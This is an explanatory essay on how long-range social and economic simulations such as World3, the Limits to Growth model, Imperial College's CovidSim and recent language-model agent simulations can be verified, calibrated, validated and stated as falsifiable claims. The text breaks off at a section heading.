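# How to Test Long-Range Social and Economic Models Against Reality

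## What long-range social models are and what it means to test one

A long-range social model is a computer simulation of how a society, or the whole world, might change over months, years or decades. Its builders write equations for how they think people, money, food, disease or natural resources affect one another. They choose starting values, and a computer calculates what follows. Governments and campaigners have used the results in arguments about major decisions, such as whether to limit economic growth or keep a whole population at home. Testing such a model means finding out whether it describes reality well enough for a particular use.

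World2 and World3, two models from the early 1970s, simulate the entire world from 1900 to 2100. World3 produced the graphs in the best-selling book *The Limits to Growth*. CovidSim, an epidemic model at Imperial College London, produced the figures in Report 9, a paper of 16 March 2020 on how to respond to COVID-19. The world models and CovidSim cover very different subjects and time spans, but they are hard to test for the same reasons.

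### Where the world models came from

In 1968 Aurelio Peccei, an Italian industrial manager, brought scientists, economists, businesspeople and officials together in an informal group, the Club of Rome. Peccei thought that poverty, pollution, population growth and other problems were so entangled that nobody could solve one of them alone. *Limits to Growth Revisited* (Hecox, 1976) traces the models to the Club's meeting in Bern in June 1970, where Jay Forrester of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) offered a method for studying these problems together, called system dynamics. Forrester was an engineer who had worked on automatic control and early computers, then moved to MIT's management school and applied the idea of feedback to companies and cities. *Computation and the Human Predicament* (Hayes, *American Scientist*, 2012) reports that he sketched a model of the world on the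 flight home.

The Club liked what it saw and set up a one-year, $250,000 research programme at MIT, with money from the Volkswagen Foundation. Forrester did not take part and published World2 independently in *World Dynamics* (1971). Dennis Meadows, his colleague and former student, led a team of seventeen that enlarged World2 into World3. The popular account, *The Limits to Growth* (Meadows, Meadows and colleagues, 1972), came out that March after a professional publicity campaign and has sold 10 million copies by Hayes's count.

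The full World3 equations appeared only in a 1974 technical volume. *The World3 model revisited in Python*, the documentation for a modern re-implementation called PyWorld3, warns that the 1974 version differs slightly in its numbers and structure from the one behind the famous graphs. Anyone testing World3 therefore has to specify which version they are using.

### What is inside World3

System dynamics describes everything as stocks, flows and feedback loops. A stock is a quantity that accumulates, like water in a bath. Flows fill it or drain it. For population the rule is plain bookkeeping:

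*population now = population a moment ago + time step × (births per year − deaths per year)*

World3 applies this to four age groups and moves people from each group to the next as they grow older. (The Pardee Center at the University of Denver builds the population part of its own long-range world model, International Futures, on the same sum.) No one disputes the bookkeeping. The guesswork enters with the flows. WorldDynamics, a software project that re-implements the world models, lists the equation for births, which in words is:

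*births per year = children per woman × people aged 15 to 44 × ½ ÷ 30*

The equation multiplies by one half because half of those people are women, and divides by 30 because a woman can bear children over 30 years. The 30 is a parameter, a number the modellers fix. The software company Wolfram distributes its own copy of World3, which starts in 1900 with 700 million people in this age group. At five children per woman, the equation gives about 58 million births a year.

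Deaths depend on life expectancy, and here the modellers had to commit themselves to much more:

*life expectancy = 28 years × food × health services × pollution × crowding*

The 28 years is another parameter, listed in Wolfram's *Life_Expectancy*. The other four terms are multipliers that the computer reads off curves, which modellers call table functions. The food curve is a handful of points joined by straight lines. The multiplier is 1 at 230 kilograms of food per person per year, which the team took as subsistence. It rises to 1.2 at twice that amount and 1.4 at five times. So a population with double the subsistence ration lives 33.6 years on average if the other three multipliers are 1.

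Some of these curves rest on data, but Meadows and colleagues had very little worldwide evidence on how pollution shortens lives. They sketched several plausible curves, tried them in the model, found that the general shape of the run hardly changed, and kept the one they thought most likely. On that curve, pollution at ten times its 1970 level cuts life expectancy by 1 per cent, and pollution at a hundred times that level cuts it by 80 per cent. The team also chose to multiply the four influences together. Hayes points out that they could have added them instead, and that the two rules can give drastically different answers when one influence collapses.

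Put births, deaths and food together and feedback loops appear. More people have more babies, who grow up and have babies in turn, which is a positive (self-reinforcing) loop. More people also means less food for each, shorter lives and more deaths, which is a negative (self-limiting) loop. World3 contains many such loops across five sectors:

- population;
- capital, meaning the factories and machines of industry together with services such as schools and hospitals;
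- agriculture, with its stock of farmland;
- nonrenewable resources, a single stock that lumps together coal, oil, iron and everything else people dig up;
- persistent pollution, also a single stock.

World2 covered similar subjects with 43 equations. World3 has about 150. By Hayes's count, only 12 of them track stocks and 21 track flows. The rest are connecting equations, like the one for life expectancy, and they introduce more than 400 constants, starting values and table entries.

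### Why the standard run overshoots

The standard run is World3 with no added policy changes. Population and industry grow until some time in the twenty-first century and then fall steeply. The cause lies in a few equations of the capital sector. Factories produce output in proportion to their number, but the economy must set some of them aside to obtain raw materials. Part of the output becomes new factories, and a fixed fraction of the old ones wears out each year. This gives:

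*yearly growth of capital = (1 − f) × s ÷ k − 1 ÷ L*

where *f* is the share of capital tied up in obtaining resources, *s* the share of output invested in new industrial capital, *k* the capital needed for one unit of yearly output and *L* the average lifetime of machinery. The model's table function for *f* is nearly flat at first and then climbs very fast. The right-hand column below shows what it does to growth if, for illustration, *s* is 30 per cent, *k* is 3 and *L* is 14 years.

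| Resources left, as a share of the 1900 stock | Share of capital spent on obtaining resources (*f*) | Growth of capital per year |
|---|---|---|
| 60% or more | 5% | +2.4% |
| 50% | 10% | +1.9% |
| 40% | 20% | +0.9% |
| 30% | 50% | −2.1% |
| 20% | 70% | −4.1% |

For most of the run, the modelled economy shows hardly any sign of trouble. In 1970 it still has about 95 per cent of its resources. Meadows and colleagues assumed a stock that would last 250 years at the 1970 rate of use, but if use grows by 4 per cent a year, it lasts only about 60. Eventually the cost of extraction rises sharply and investment can no longer replace worn-out machinery. (In the real model *s* falls too, because industry gets only what agriculture, services and consumption leave over.) Farming and medicine, which by then depend on industrial goods, also decline. Population keeps rising for a while, because the parents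 of the next generation are already alive and family habits take a generation or more to adjust. Finally, lack of food and health care drives up the death rate.

Doubling the resources does not prevent the collapse, because industry grows larger and pollution brings it down instead. Meadows and colleagues took this as a sign that the structure of the system (fast growth, fixed limits and slow reactions) mattered much more to the pattern than the exact numbers.

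### Other kinds of model

System dynamics is one of several schools of modelling. Econometric models are equations that economists fit statistically to past data, so each coefficient comes with a measure of how firmly the data support it. General-equilibrium models describe households and firms that respond to prices, and solve for the prices at which supply equals demand in all markets at once. Agent-based models simulate individual people or firms, each with its own rules of behaviour, and the totals result from their interactions. Epidemic models track people as they pass from susceptible to infected to immune or dead.

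System dynamicists and econometricians disagree about what counts as evidence. *The World Model Controversy* (2005), a working paper from the University of Bergen, presents the dispute over World2 as partly a clash between the two schools. The economist William Nordhaus's complaint that Forrester had measured things without data is part of that clash. Econometricians see a hand-drawn curve linking two variables as lacking a measurement, while system dynamicists think it would be a bigger error to leave out the link, because that assumes the effect is zero.

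### Report 9

Report 9, *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions* (Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues, 2020), uses an epidemic model to estimate how different policies would affect deaths and hospital demand. Non-pharmaceutical interventions are measures such as home isolation and school closure. The model is adapted from an existing simulation for planning against pandemic influenza. It is individual-based, which means it simulates each person in an artificial population. People are spread over the map according to population density, and each has a household and, where it applies, a school or workplace. Infection passes between people who meet, about a third of it at home, a third at school or work and a third elsewhere.

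The key quantity is the reproduction number, R, the average number of people whom each infected person infects. Above 1 the epidemic grows, and below 1 it shrinks. For the start of the epidemic, with nobody immune, Ferguson and colleagues took a value of 2.4 from the early growth of cases in Wuhan, and also tried values from 2.0 to 2.6. With 6.5 days between one infection and the next, ten rounds take about two months, and by the tenth round a single case has led to more than 6,000 new ones. Growth stops when the virus runs short of people to infect. In the simplest textbook model, where everybody mixes with everybody, the share *z* of people who eventually catch the disease solves

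*z = 1 − e^(−2.4z)*

which gives about 88 per cent. The Imperial simulation, with its households and workplaces, gave 81 per cent. The team put the share of infected people who die at 0.9 per cent. For some 65 million people in Great Britain, a back-of-the-envelope multiplication then comes to roughly 475,000 deaths, and the simulation, which also takes account of age, gave 510,000. For the United States it gave 2.2 million.

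Those two numbers were repeated around the world, often without the condition that governments do nothing and people do not change their behaviour on their own. Ferguson and colleagues themselves called that case unlikely. The numbers are a projection of what follows from certain assumptions, not a prediction of what will happen. The team based its policy advice on a comparison of milder measures with suppression, which means pushing R below 1 and holding it there. It projected that a package of milder measures would halve the deaths but still leave peak demand for intensive-care beds eight times above capacity, so it preferred suppression. Whether events bore this out is a separate and difficult question.

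### Verification, calibration, validation

Verification means checking that the code does what its authors intended. Mistakes are easy to make. For example, WorldDynamics publishes a list of World3 equations in which the formula for total fertility appears beside the symbol for the effect of pollution on life expectancy. A programmer who copied that line literally would get a broken model, even if the theory were sound. Meadows and colleagues considered it an advantage of their method that a computer traces the consequences of assumptions without error, but this point applies only to verification, because a computer traces the consequences of false assumptions just as accurately.

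Calibration means adjusting a model's parameters until its output fits known data. Ferguson and colleagues let infections enter each country from early January 2020 at a rate they tuned until the model reproduced the deaths recorded by 14 March. This is a sensible way to set a simulation's starting point, but the match with those deaths is not evidence for the model, because the tuning guaranteed it. Half as many infections with twice the fatality rate could have produced the same number of deaths.

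Validation is the actual test of whether a model describes reality well enough for its stated use. A model can fully pass verification and calibration and still fail validation.

### Falsifiability and the side assumptions

The philosopher of science Karl Popper gave the best-known account of what a test can achieve. A theory is false if observers do not see what it implies they will see, but it may still be false if they do, because something else could have caused the same observation. Evidence can therefore refute a general theory but never prove it, and a scientific theory should be falsifiable, meaning that its author can say what would count against it.

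No theory implies an observation by itself. It needs side assumptions, which philosophers call auxiliary hypotheses, such as that the instruments work, that the input data are right, and that nothing else interferes. When the prediction fails, logic shows only that the theory or at least one of the assumptions is false. This is the Duhem–Quine thesis, named after the physicist Pierre Duhem and the philosopher W. V. O. Quine.

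Long-range social models rely on hundreds of side assumptions, and a defender can blame one of them when a forecast fails. If the world's industry is still growing in 2080, a defender of World3 can say that the resource estimate was too low and the theory of overshoot is fine. If far fewer than 510,000 people die in Great Britain, a defender of CovidSim can say that the forecast assumed the country would do nothing, and it did something. A defence can be correct, as the second one is, and still leave the model untested.

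### Can anyone validate a model at all?

The most cited argument that nobody can verify a numerical model comes from Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994), in *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences*. They were writing about the groundwater and rock models that engineers used to argue that nuclear waste sites were safe, but thought the same held for many biological and economic models. They use "verify" literally, to mean showing that something is true, which goes beyond checking code.

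Proof, they say, is possible only in a closed system, such as pure mathematics, where every relevant component is known and fixed. Suppose an author promises to stay home and revise a paper if it rains tomorrow. It rains, but a friend finds the house empty because the author's mother has died. The promise was sincere but incomplete, and no one could have listed in advance everything it left out. Models of nature are open in this way for several reasons. Their parameters are only partly known, and they average over detail that may matter. The data that modellers check them against also contain assumptions, as any figure for the Earth's average temperature does.

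A model that agrees with the data may still be wrong, because different models can produce the same output and two errors can cancel. Inferring that a model is true because it matches the data is the fallacy of affirming the consequent. Someone who stays home whenever it rains may also be home on a dry day, so finding them there does not prove that it is raining. Oreskes and colleagues also sharply criticize the common practice of calibrating a model on half of the data and "verifying" it on the other half. In their experience, the second comparison usually goes badly and the modellers adjust the parameters again, so the supposed test becomes more calibration. They cite a review of five cases in which researchers returned to a groundwater model years later to check its predictions. None of the five had predicted the future accurately.

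A model can still be confirmed to a degree. It deserves more confidence as successful comparisons grow in number and variety, though we can never be certain of it. Oreskes and colleagues conclude that models are mainly useful for guiding further research and challenging existing beliefs.

Many modellers accept the logic but reject the conclusion that validation is hopeless. Rykiel (1996) surveyed the dispute among ecologists and found that some considered validation essential, some considered it impossible, and others held that a model can only be invalidated. Much of the disagreement is about what "validation" means. If it means proof of truth, Oreskes and colleagues are right. But a model can also be tested on whether it serves its purpose, just as a road map can be tested on whether it gets people to the station. Forrester took roughly this view. In a paper with Peter Senge that Hayes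 quotes, he described the final goal of validation as getting other people to trust a model enough to change policy because of it.

Oreskes and colleagues anticipated this reply. If a model need only be adequate for a purpose, someone has to decide what is adequate, and a modeller whose model falls short can always lower the standard. This is a real danger when standards are vague or movable, but modellers can prevent it by writing down the model's intended use and the standard it must meet before they see the result. Oreskes and colleagues also allow that one can fairly judge a model's performance relative to data and to other models, which is most of what a test for a stated use requires.

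The stated use then has to match the actual use. Meadows and colleagues said that their graphs were not exact predictions. They wanted the broad pattern, much as one can say that a ball thrown upward will slow, stop and fall without knowing how high it will go. *New Truths Begin as Heresies* (Lane, 2019), a defence of the work from within system dynamics, insists that the world models were never forecasts and offered "policy insight". But Hayes notes that Forrester recommended to a congressional committee that governments curb investment in industry and food production to slow population growth. A model used to support such advice needs a much stricter test than one used for insight.

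Even the modest use is hard to test. Meadows and colleagues described several ways a growing population can meet its limits. It can level off smoothly, overshoot and oscillate, or overshoot and collapse. All of these begin with the same rising curve, and in the standard run population only rises from 1900 to 1970. A model built to tell these futures apart could match all seventy years and still predict the wrong one.

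## Why most of these models are never tested

In March 1972, the same month *The Limits to Growth* came out, a United States government commission on population published its findings. It had asked how the country's resources and environment would differ over the next half-century if families had three children instead of two. The commission based its answer partly on a computer model that R. G. Ridker and colleagues at Resources for the Future (RfF), a research institute in Washington, had built within a year.

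### A model that nobody could run again

The RfF model divides the economy into 185 industries and uses a table of how much each industry must buy from every other to produce a dollar's worth of goods. It calculates each industry's output from a forecast of population and spending, then multiplies that output by fixed amounts of minerals used and pollution emitted per unit of output. Mineral use and pollution have no effect on the economy in the model, so the modelled factories keep using a metal even after it runs out.

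In the high-growth run, the United States consumed 206 million tons of copper between 1968 and 2020, two-thirds of the world's known reserves in 1970. It also consumed more than one and a half times the world's known tungsten. Ridker's team nevertheless concluded that mineral shortages would cause no significant loss of welfare, because higher prices would bring in new supplies and manufacturers would switch to other materials. They may have been right, but in the model neither supply nor the choice of materials responds to scarcity. The conclusion came from the team's judgement rather than the model's output, and it is hard to see what output would have counted against it.

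Each run cost $56 in computer time, and interpreting it took more than a working day. The team ran the model often enough to remove obviously unreasonable behaviour, then ran the scenarios the commission wanted. They did no sensitivity tests, which measure how much the results change when the inputs change. All the scenarios assume that output per hour of work grows by 2.5 per cent a year, which more than triples it in fifty years, and nobody tried a lower figure.

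The team never published the equations and left out the figures for energy use, so outsiders cannot check what the commission wrote about fuel supplies. Some years later the team could no longer repeat its own runs.

The carelessness in RfF was not unusual. In the 1980s two system dynamicists, one of them from the World3 team, examined it along with eight other models of whole economies or societies, most of them meant to guide governments and aid agencies. They admitted preferring small feedback models like their own, but they found weak testing in every school of modelling. Only four of the nine teams had published their equations. Eight had compared their model with historical data, but none seemed to gain much confidence from the match. The reviewers suspected that most models pass this test so easily that it has become a formality. When teams tried out policies, they tried increasing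 fertiliser use, the pace of technical progress and the role of government, but hardly ever tried reducing them.

The two best-tested models were doctoral theses. The reviewers concluded that universities hold graduate students to much higher standards of testing than professors or professional modellers.

### No agreement on how to test

The makers of the first seven global models, including World3, discussed testing at a symposium of the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis in Austria. *Groping in the dark* (Meadows, Richardson and Bruckmann, 1982) contains the proceedings. The modellers agreed that nobody should expect precise predictions from a computer model of a social system, but they agreed to disagree on eleven questions, including "How should a model be tested?"

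Some participants thought that testing should give the modeller a feel for how the system works, while others wanted models that could "stand up in court". They also disagreed about whether the available methods were good enough. One participant suggested letting the people who stood to lose most from a model's conclusions test it, and another wanted an independent tester on every team.

Modellers themselves gave several reasons for doing so little testing. A team with close ties to a client may not want to know the result of a test, and its members may not notice the assumptions built into their model's structure. Modellers also often come to doubt a model while still building it, lose interest in testing it and start on a better one.

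### How often modellers test

Heath, Hill and Ciarallo (2009) reviewed 279 publications on agent-based models in *A Survey of Agent-Based Modeling Practices (January 1998 to July 2008)*. Only 35 per cent included checks of both the model's assumptions and its output. Another 36 per cent included checks of one, and 29 per cent included checks of neither.

This count is lenient, because Heath and colleagues accepted any check without judging its quality. Of the models with some validation, 95 per cent had been checked only by expert opinion or a rough comparison of patterns, with no statistical test. Practice improved over the decade, and the share of models with both checks averaged just under 43 per cent from 2005 to 2008. The share also varied widely between fields, from 78 per cent in ecology and 70 per cent in biology to 28 per cent in social science, 20 per cent in economics and 17 per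 cent in military studies.

Integrated assessment models combine the economy, energy use and the environment, and governments use them to compare climate policies. In *Global Modelling*, Janssen and de Vries judged in the late 1990s that there were too few data to calibrate these models satisfactorily, let alone validate them. They thought the old objections to World2 and World3 still applied to these newer models.

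Some energy modellers check one model against another instead of against real data. According to *Long-term electricity market agent based model validation using genetic algorithm based optimization* (2020), the makers of OSeMOSYS and Temoa compared their models with an established one, MARKAL/TIMES, on an invented energy system named UTOPIA. If the results agree, the programs do similar calculations, but they may all be wrong about any real country.

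### Simulations with language models

Since 2023 many researchers have used large language models, the technology behind chatbots, as the agents in simulations. In an early and much-copied example, twenty-five agents in a simulated village keep daily routines, remember events and make friends. These agents talk and reason far more like people than the agents in older models, which follow simple rules.

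Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, examined 35 simulations of human behaviour that use language models. Validation was entirely subjective in 15 of them and mainly subjective in another 7. For example, researchers asked people whether the agents seemed believable, or argued that the results looked like a familiar social pattern. Some asked a language model to do the judging. No team carried out the sensitivity analysis that Larooij and Törnberg considered necessary, and most relied on a single run, although a language model can respond differently to the same input each time.

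Even the teams that compared their simulation with data often chose data that had little to do with its purpose. Researchers simulate social media mainly to learn how a platform's design or algorithms change what users do. But the teams tended to check whether the simulated posts read like real ones, which is a poor test of when and how users react to each other.

Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, showed how much an unchecked detail can matter. They had language models play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if both cooperate. Every player received the same description of a strategic person who wants the highest payoff. Ye and colleagues changed only the layout of that description, from a paragraph to a bulleted list or a table,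 and ran each version 30 times. Changing the layout moved the rate of cooperation by 76 percentage points in one language model and by 1 point in another. Someone who had tried only one layout and one language model could easily have published an effect of formatting as a finding about human cooperation.

Few researchers run such checks, and the field is growing fast. *The Silicon Society Cookbook* (2026) reports that a Google Scholar search for "LLM social simulation" on 31 March 2026 returned 4,200 results for that year.

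Language models have a better record at predicting the results of single experiments. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes work in which GPT-4 predicted how experimental treatments would affect people, and its predictions correlated at about 0.85 to 0.94 with the measured effects. These results concern average responses to a single experiment, and do not show that thousands of simulated people who influence one another for months will behave like a society. Other studies, summarised in *Enhancing LLMs with Cognitive-Affective Personality Inference for Simulating Human Social-Psychological Behavior* (2026), found that simulated samples vary less than real ones and get the size of effects wrong.

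### What stands in the way

The most obvious obstacle is time. The World3 runs date from 1972 and end in 2100, so nobody on the team is likely to live to see the end of them, and funding ends much sooner. Two of the nine models that the two reviewers examined, one of Korean agriculture and one of Mexican agriculture, guided decisions for a while but fell into disuse after their makers left. After that, it was nobody's job to compare the results with events. The early years of a long run can still be tested, although for World3 such tests do little to settle whether the model is right.

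Clients usually need an answer by a deadline. Ridker's team had one year. The Imperial College team had much less, and published Report 9 two days after the last deaths they had used to tune their model. Testing it on later deaths would have meant waiting weeks while the epidemic grew. A model can be tested later, but by then the client has made the decision and may have no reason to pay for the test.

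Missing data are a harder problem to solve. Janssen and de Vries point out that calibrating a global model may use up all the available data, leaving none to test it on. For the world as a whole, the only experiment is what actually happens. Experiments on smaller societies are rarely possible either. In *From Agent Simulation to Social Simulator*, Xue, Zhou and colleagues (2025) attribute this to cost, legal limits and the harm that experiments could do to participants.

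Still, modellers can do more with patchy data than most try. The builders of E3ME, a model of the world economy and its energy use, ran an earlier version over the period from about 1970 to 2007, despite gaps in the records for places such as the Soviet bloc. *Environmental impact assessment for climate change policy* (2017) calls the result relatively successful. Economists often fit such equations to data from the same decades, which would make the match weaker evidence than it looks, but others can at least inspect it. *Long-run evolution of the global economy* (2016) points out that forecasters routinely run weather, climate and financial models over the past, and says long-run economic models need no exemption.

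The time and money needed to test a model grow quickly with its size. At one run a day, Ridker's team would have needed about six months to vary a single set of 185 coefficients one at a time, and the model had many sets. Varying inputs in combination is far more expensive. Ten uncertain inputs with three possible values each give 59,049 combinations, which would cost $3.3 million at $56 a run. Computing is now so cheap that anyone can run World3 on a laptop, so cost is no longer an excuse for not testing it. But simulations that use language models have brought the problem back, because they need orders of magnitude more computing than conventional ones.

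How much work modellers stand to lose if their model is disproved depends partly on how large they choose to make it. In its reply to a questionnaire in *Groping in the dark*, the World3 team argued that a big general-purpose model takes so much work that its makers are tempted to keep using it whatever happens. The team thought modellers would be more willing to see their models disproved if each model were smaller and dealt with a single clear problem.

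Modelers also revise their models before the forecast dates arrive. Ridker was unhappy with the shortcuts that the deadline had forced on his team, and he found money to redo the study with a more complex model. The World3 team issued a revised version in 2004. There are usually good reasons for a revision, but the new version has no record yet, and if the old one turns out wrong, its makers can reply that they have already replaced it. Simulations that use language models have an extra difficulty, because a finding from one language model may disappear in the next.

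Often no usable copy of a model survives. Only 44 of the 279 publications that Heath and colleagues examined gave the location of the complete model, and more than a third did not name the software. Military and business modellers have reasons for secrecy, but even among social scientists only 27 per cent gave access. World3 is one of the few old models that people can still test, mainly because its authors eventually published the equations.

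Finally, testing brings modellers little reward. The economist Clopper Almon, whose model Ridker's team adapted, once took a table of American industry for 1958 and tried to bring it up to 1963 with the trends that the model used. Almon reported openly that the results repeatedly failed to match the published statistics. That was a failure over five years, and the RfF team went on to use the same approach for fifty. (Their trends may have been better than Almon's.)

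Among the nine models, careful testing did not bring success. Anthony Picardi of MIT built a small model of nomads and their cattle in the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara, for the United States aid agency. He varied all the model's uncertain parameters, documented it clearly and concluded that well-meant aid could make matters worse. An agency official in Niger said the agency had ordered the preliminary report thrown away because of glaring errors, while the MIT side accused the agency of burying the findings. The model of Mexican agriculture had hardly any testing of this kind, yet the World Bank used it and it won a prestigious prize. Nine models are too few to prove a rule, but all their makers prospered, most with bigger projects and better funding, whether or not anyone had tested their work.

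### "It is for understanding, not forecasting"

Many modellers, like the defenders of the world models, reply that their models are not meant to forecast. *Energy systems models are diagnostic tools, not projection machines* (2026), for example, states this view. Of the 279 models that Heath and colleagues classified, they judged that none was a predictor, 60 per cent served to give partial insight into a system and 40 per cent served to generate hypotheses about it. Only 12 per cent of the hypothesis-generating models had both kinds of validation, compared with 51 per cent of the others.

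The defence works well for some models. The economist Thomas Schelling put two kinds of people on a grid and moved anyone who had too few neighbours of the same kind. Even quite mild preferences produced sharply separated neighbourhoods. Schelling didn't need data from real cities, because the claim was only that mild preferences *can* produce segregation, and running the model proves it. The model is also simple enough for a reader to understand why it happens.

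Schelling's model does not establish that mild preferences produced segregation in any particular city. Larooij and Törnberg explain that an agent-based model can show that a mechanism is sufficient to produce a pattern, but that other mechanisms may produce the same one. They note that Schelling's model makes segregation seem natural and leaves out causes such as structural racism and redlining, the practice of refusing loans in Black neighbourhoods.

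Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues (2026), in *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap*, reviewed 74 studies of simulations with language models and sorted the possible uses by how much support they have:

| Use | Judgement of Taillandier and colleagues | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Games for teaching and role-play | Valuable | Safeguards against invented facts |
| Exploring ideas and forming hypotheses | Defensible under conditions | The pattern survives repeated runs, reworded instructions and a different language model, and data could contradict it |
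| Explaining causes | Only when the language model is a limited part of a model with explicit rules | Tests against data at several levels, and a better explanation than a simple model gives |
| Exact forecasts, such as election results | Unsupported | Guarantees that current methods do not offer |

Even the modest second use, understanding, requires tests. The model does not have to forecast correctly, but its result should not depend on details the modeller considers irrelevant. Otherwise the modeller has learned about those details and not about society. Ye and colleagues agree, and they set the highest standard for models used to judge policies.

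This defence partly applies to World3. Its equations show one way that overshoot and collapse can happen. A patient reader can trace the steps, but cannot tell from the equations alone whether the actual world economy works that way.

The RfF model has a much weaker claim to have provided understanding. The two reviewers doubted that anyone on the teams behind the four most complicated models, including RfF's, understood what their model did and why. If they were right, those models provided neither forecasts nor understanding. The modellers also could not control what clients learned from their work. Ridker's team found that economic growth would add more to resource use and pollution than population growth would, but the population commission left this finding out of its summary for the President and Congress.

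## Stating a model's claims so that they can fail

Anyone who wants to test a model has to begin by writing down what it claims. No event could show the claim "if things go on as they are, growth may end in a crisis" to be wrong. It has no date, so a defender can always ask for more time. It doesn't specify what is growing or how large a fall would be a crisis. Nobody can tell whether things have gone on "as they are", and "may" fits any outcome. If someone produces figures that seem to contradict it, the author can still reply that it was only a scenario, not a forecast.

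*The Limits to Growth* contains examples of all these ways to avoid refutation, along with several claims that events could refute. Much of the long dispute over whether the book was right comes from readers who confused the two kinds of claim.

### What the book commits its authors to

Meadows and colleagues' main conclusion is that if present trends in population, industry, pollution, food production and resource use continue unchanged, the world will reach the limits to growth "sometime within the next one hundred years". The most probable result, they write, is a "rather sudden and uncontrollable decline" in population and industrial capacity.

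The claim has a definite deadline of 2072, a hundred years after publication, but the rest is less precise. "Most probable" might mean 90 per cent, or it might mean 40 per cent if the team thought a smooth levelling-off and an oscillation were each less likely than a collapse. A world that levelled off peacefully in 2060 would therefore not clearly refute the claim.

The condition that the trends continue causes more trouble, because the team never specified how much change would break it. A falling birth rate on its own cannot, since the birth rate also falls gradually in the standard run, which is supposed to show the world without major change. World population growth has slowed since 1970, when it was 2.1 per cent a year, but a defender cannot cite the falling birth rate alone to argue that the trends did not continue and the conclusion no longer applies.

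Meadows and colleagues call the exact timing of events in the standard run "not meaningful", but they say "with some confidence" that, without major change in the present system, growth "will certainly stop" within a century. "Some confidence" and "certainly" imply different odds, so it is hard to know what probability to attach to the forecast.

The team's comparison with a thrown ball, which must fall even if nobody knows how high it will go, describes a refutable prediction because everyone knows roughly how long a throw lasts. A ball still rising after a minute would disprove it. A claim about the broad pattern of the next century can be refuted in the same way if its author gives a latest date for each stage.

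Meadows and colleagues deliberately left the vertical scales off their graphs and made the time axis vague, to stop people from reading too much into the numbers. Readers measured the curves anyway and got different dates. In the *New York Times* of 2 April 1972, the economists Peter Passell, Marc Roberts and Leonard Ross put the fall in income per person at around 2020. Nordhaus (1992), reviewing the team's sequel, *Beyond the Limits*, in *Lethal Model 2*, reported that industrial output per person peaks around 2010 in its version of the standard run. Lomborg (2012), in *Environmental Alarmism, Then and Now*, dated the collapse to just after 2010. In the Club of Rome's *Data check on the world model that forecast global collapse* (2021), welfare stalls around 2020 and collapse sets in around 2030. Some of the spread comes from differences between versions of World3, but a critic who wants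 the model to have failed can still choose 2010, while a defender can choose 2030.

Some statements in the book are ordinary forecasts that are easy to check. Meadows and colleagues expected about 7 billion people in 2000 unless death rates rose sharply. Death rates did not rise sharply, and the population was just over 6 billion. This was a fairly poor forecast, which overestimated the increase since 1970 by about a third. Their carbon dioxide forecast was good. Assuming that fossil fuel use kept growing, they expected 380 parts per million in the air in 2000, and the recorded value was 370, as the blogger eoinaldo points out in *The Limits to Growth and the Return of Models of Doom*.

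### Did the book say that oil would run out by 1990?

The best-known charge against the book is that it forecast the exhaustion of oil by 1990 or so. The charge comes from a table of nineteen fuels and minerals. For each one, Meadows and colleagues calculated how long known reserves would last if the world went on using them at a steadily growing rate:

*years left = ln(r × s + 1) ÷ r*

Here *s* is the number of years the reserves would last at constant use, *r* is the yearly growth in use and ln is the natural logarithm. For oil, *s* was 31 and *r* was 0.039, so the formula gives 20 years, or 1990 if counted from 1970. With five times the reserves, it gives 50 years.

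Bardi (2011), in *Cassandra's curse*, blames the spread of this reading mainly on a 1989 *Forbes* article by the science journalist Ronald Bailey. Bailey counted from 1972 and took the book to predict that oil would run out in 1992. Others repeated the list, including the economist Robert Stavins in an academic journal. In testimony to a congressional subcommittee, Bailey (2004) wrote that the book had predicted the world would use up its known supplies of six resources, including gold and natural gas, in 1992. That does not match even the table, which lists nine years for gold and twenty-two for natural gas.

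The book contains no such forecast. Reserves are only the deposits that companies have already found and can mine at a profit, and companies look for more as they need them. Right after the table, Meadows and colleagues warn that actual supplies will depend on much more complicated factors. They then describe a separate model in which rising costs slow the use of chromium, so it lasts 125 years instead of the table's 95. In the standard run, the shortage comes only in the twenty-first century.

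The original wording contributed to the misreading, though. It described the figures as the "probable lifetime" of each resource if growth in use continued, and said that copper "would actually last only 21 years" at that rate. A hurried reader could easily miss the condition.

The critics' own numbers show that the table went wrong on gold because the book's fivefold allowance for new discoveries was much too small. Known gold reserves were 10,980 tons in 1970. By Lomborg's count, miners dug up 81,410 tons over the next forty years and still had 51,000 tons in reserve, which together make twelve times the 1970 figure. For copper, Bailey reported that reserves in 2004 would last 33 years at that year's rate of mining, against 36 years in the 1972 table. That figure had hardly changed in three decades, so it did not count down the years until copper ran out.

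### Prediction, projection and scenario

Donella Meadows, one of the book's authors, answered the critics in a 1995 column that is dated 2012 on the web (Meadows, 2012). She insists that the book "makes no absolute predictions" and gives only "if, then" scenarios, some of them very optimistic. She adds that nobody ever accused the team of being too optimistic in those scenarios. Lomborg calls this kind of defence "sophistry", because the authors presented the book, and readers understood it, as a forecast that the world would soon run out of many resources.

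A scenario is a run of the model under stated assumptions. What comes out is a projection, which applies only if the assumptions hold. A prediction leaves no condition open. By these definitions Donella Meadows is right about the oil, and right that the computer runs are projections. But "no absolute predictions" goes too far for a book that says growth "will certainly stop" and rules out any levelling-off of population before 2000. (The second of these was correct.)

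Lomborg is wrong to treat every number in the book as a prediction, but he has a point about its purpose. The book urged the world to halt growth. That advice rests on the belief that the standard run's assumptions would more or less hold unless people acted, and this belief about the real world can be mistaken.

People often treat the same model as both a forecast and a scenario. At a webinar for the fiftieth anniversary of *The Limits to Growth*, the climate scientist Johan Rockström praised Dennis Meadows for "not doing any predictions" and then said that "we still follow a pathway to disaster". eoinaldo thinks the book has lasted because people stopped judging it as a forecast and came to value it as a moral story. The same confusion affects climate research, where an extreme emissions scenario, SSP5-8.5 (the successor to RCP8.5), gradually came to serve as a baseline forecast. Supporters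 who credit a model with foresight when its curves match events cannot excuse it as only a scenario when they don't.

### Vague words for probability

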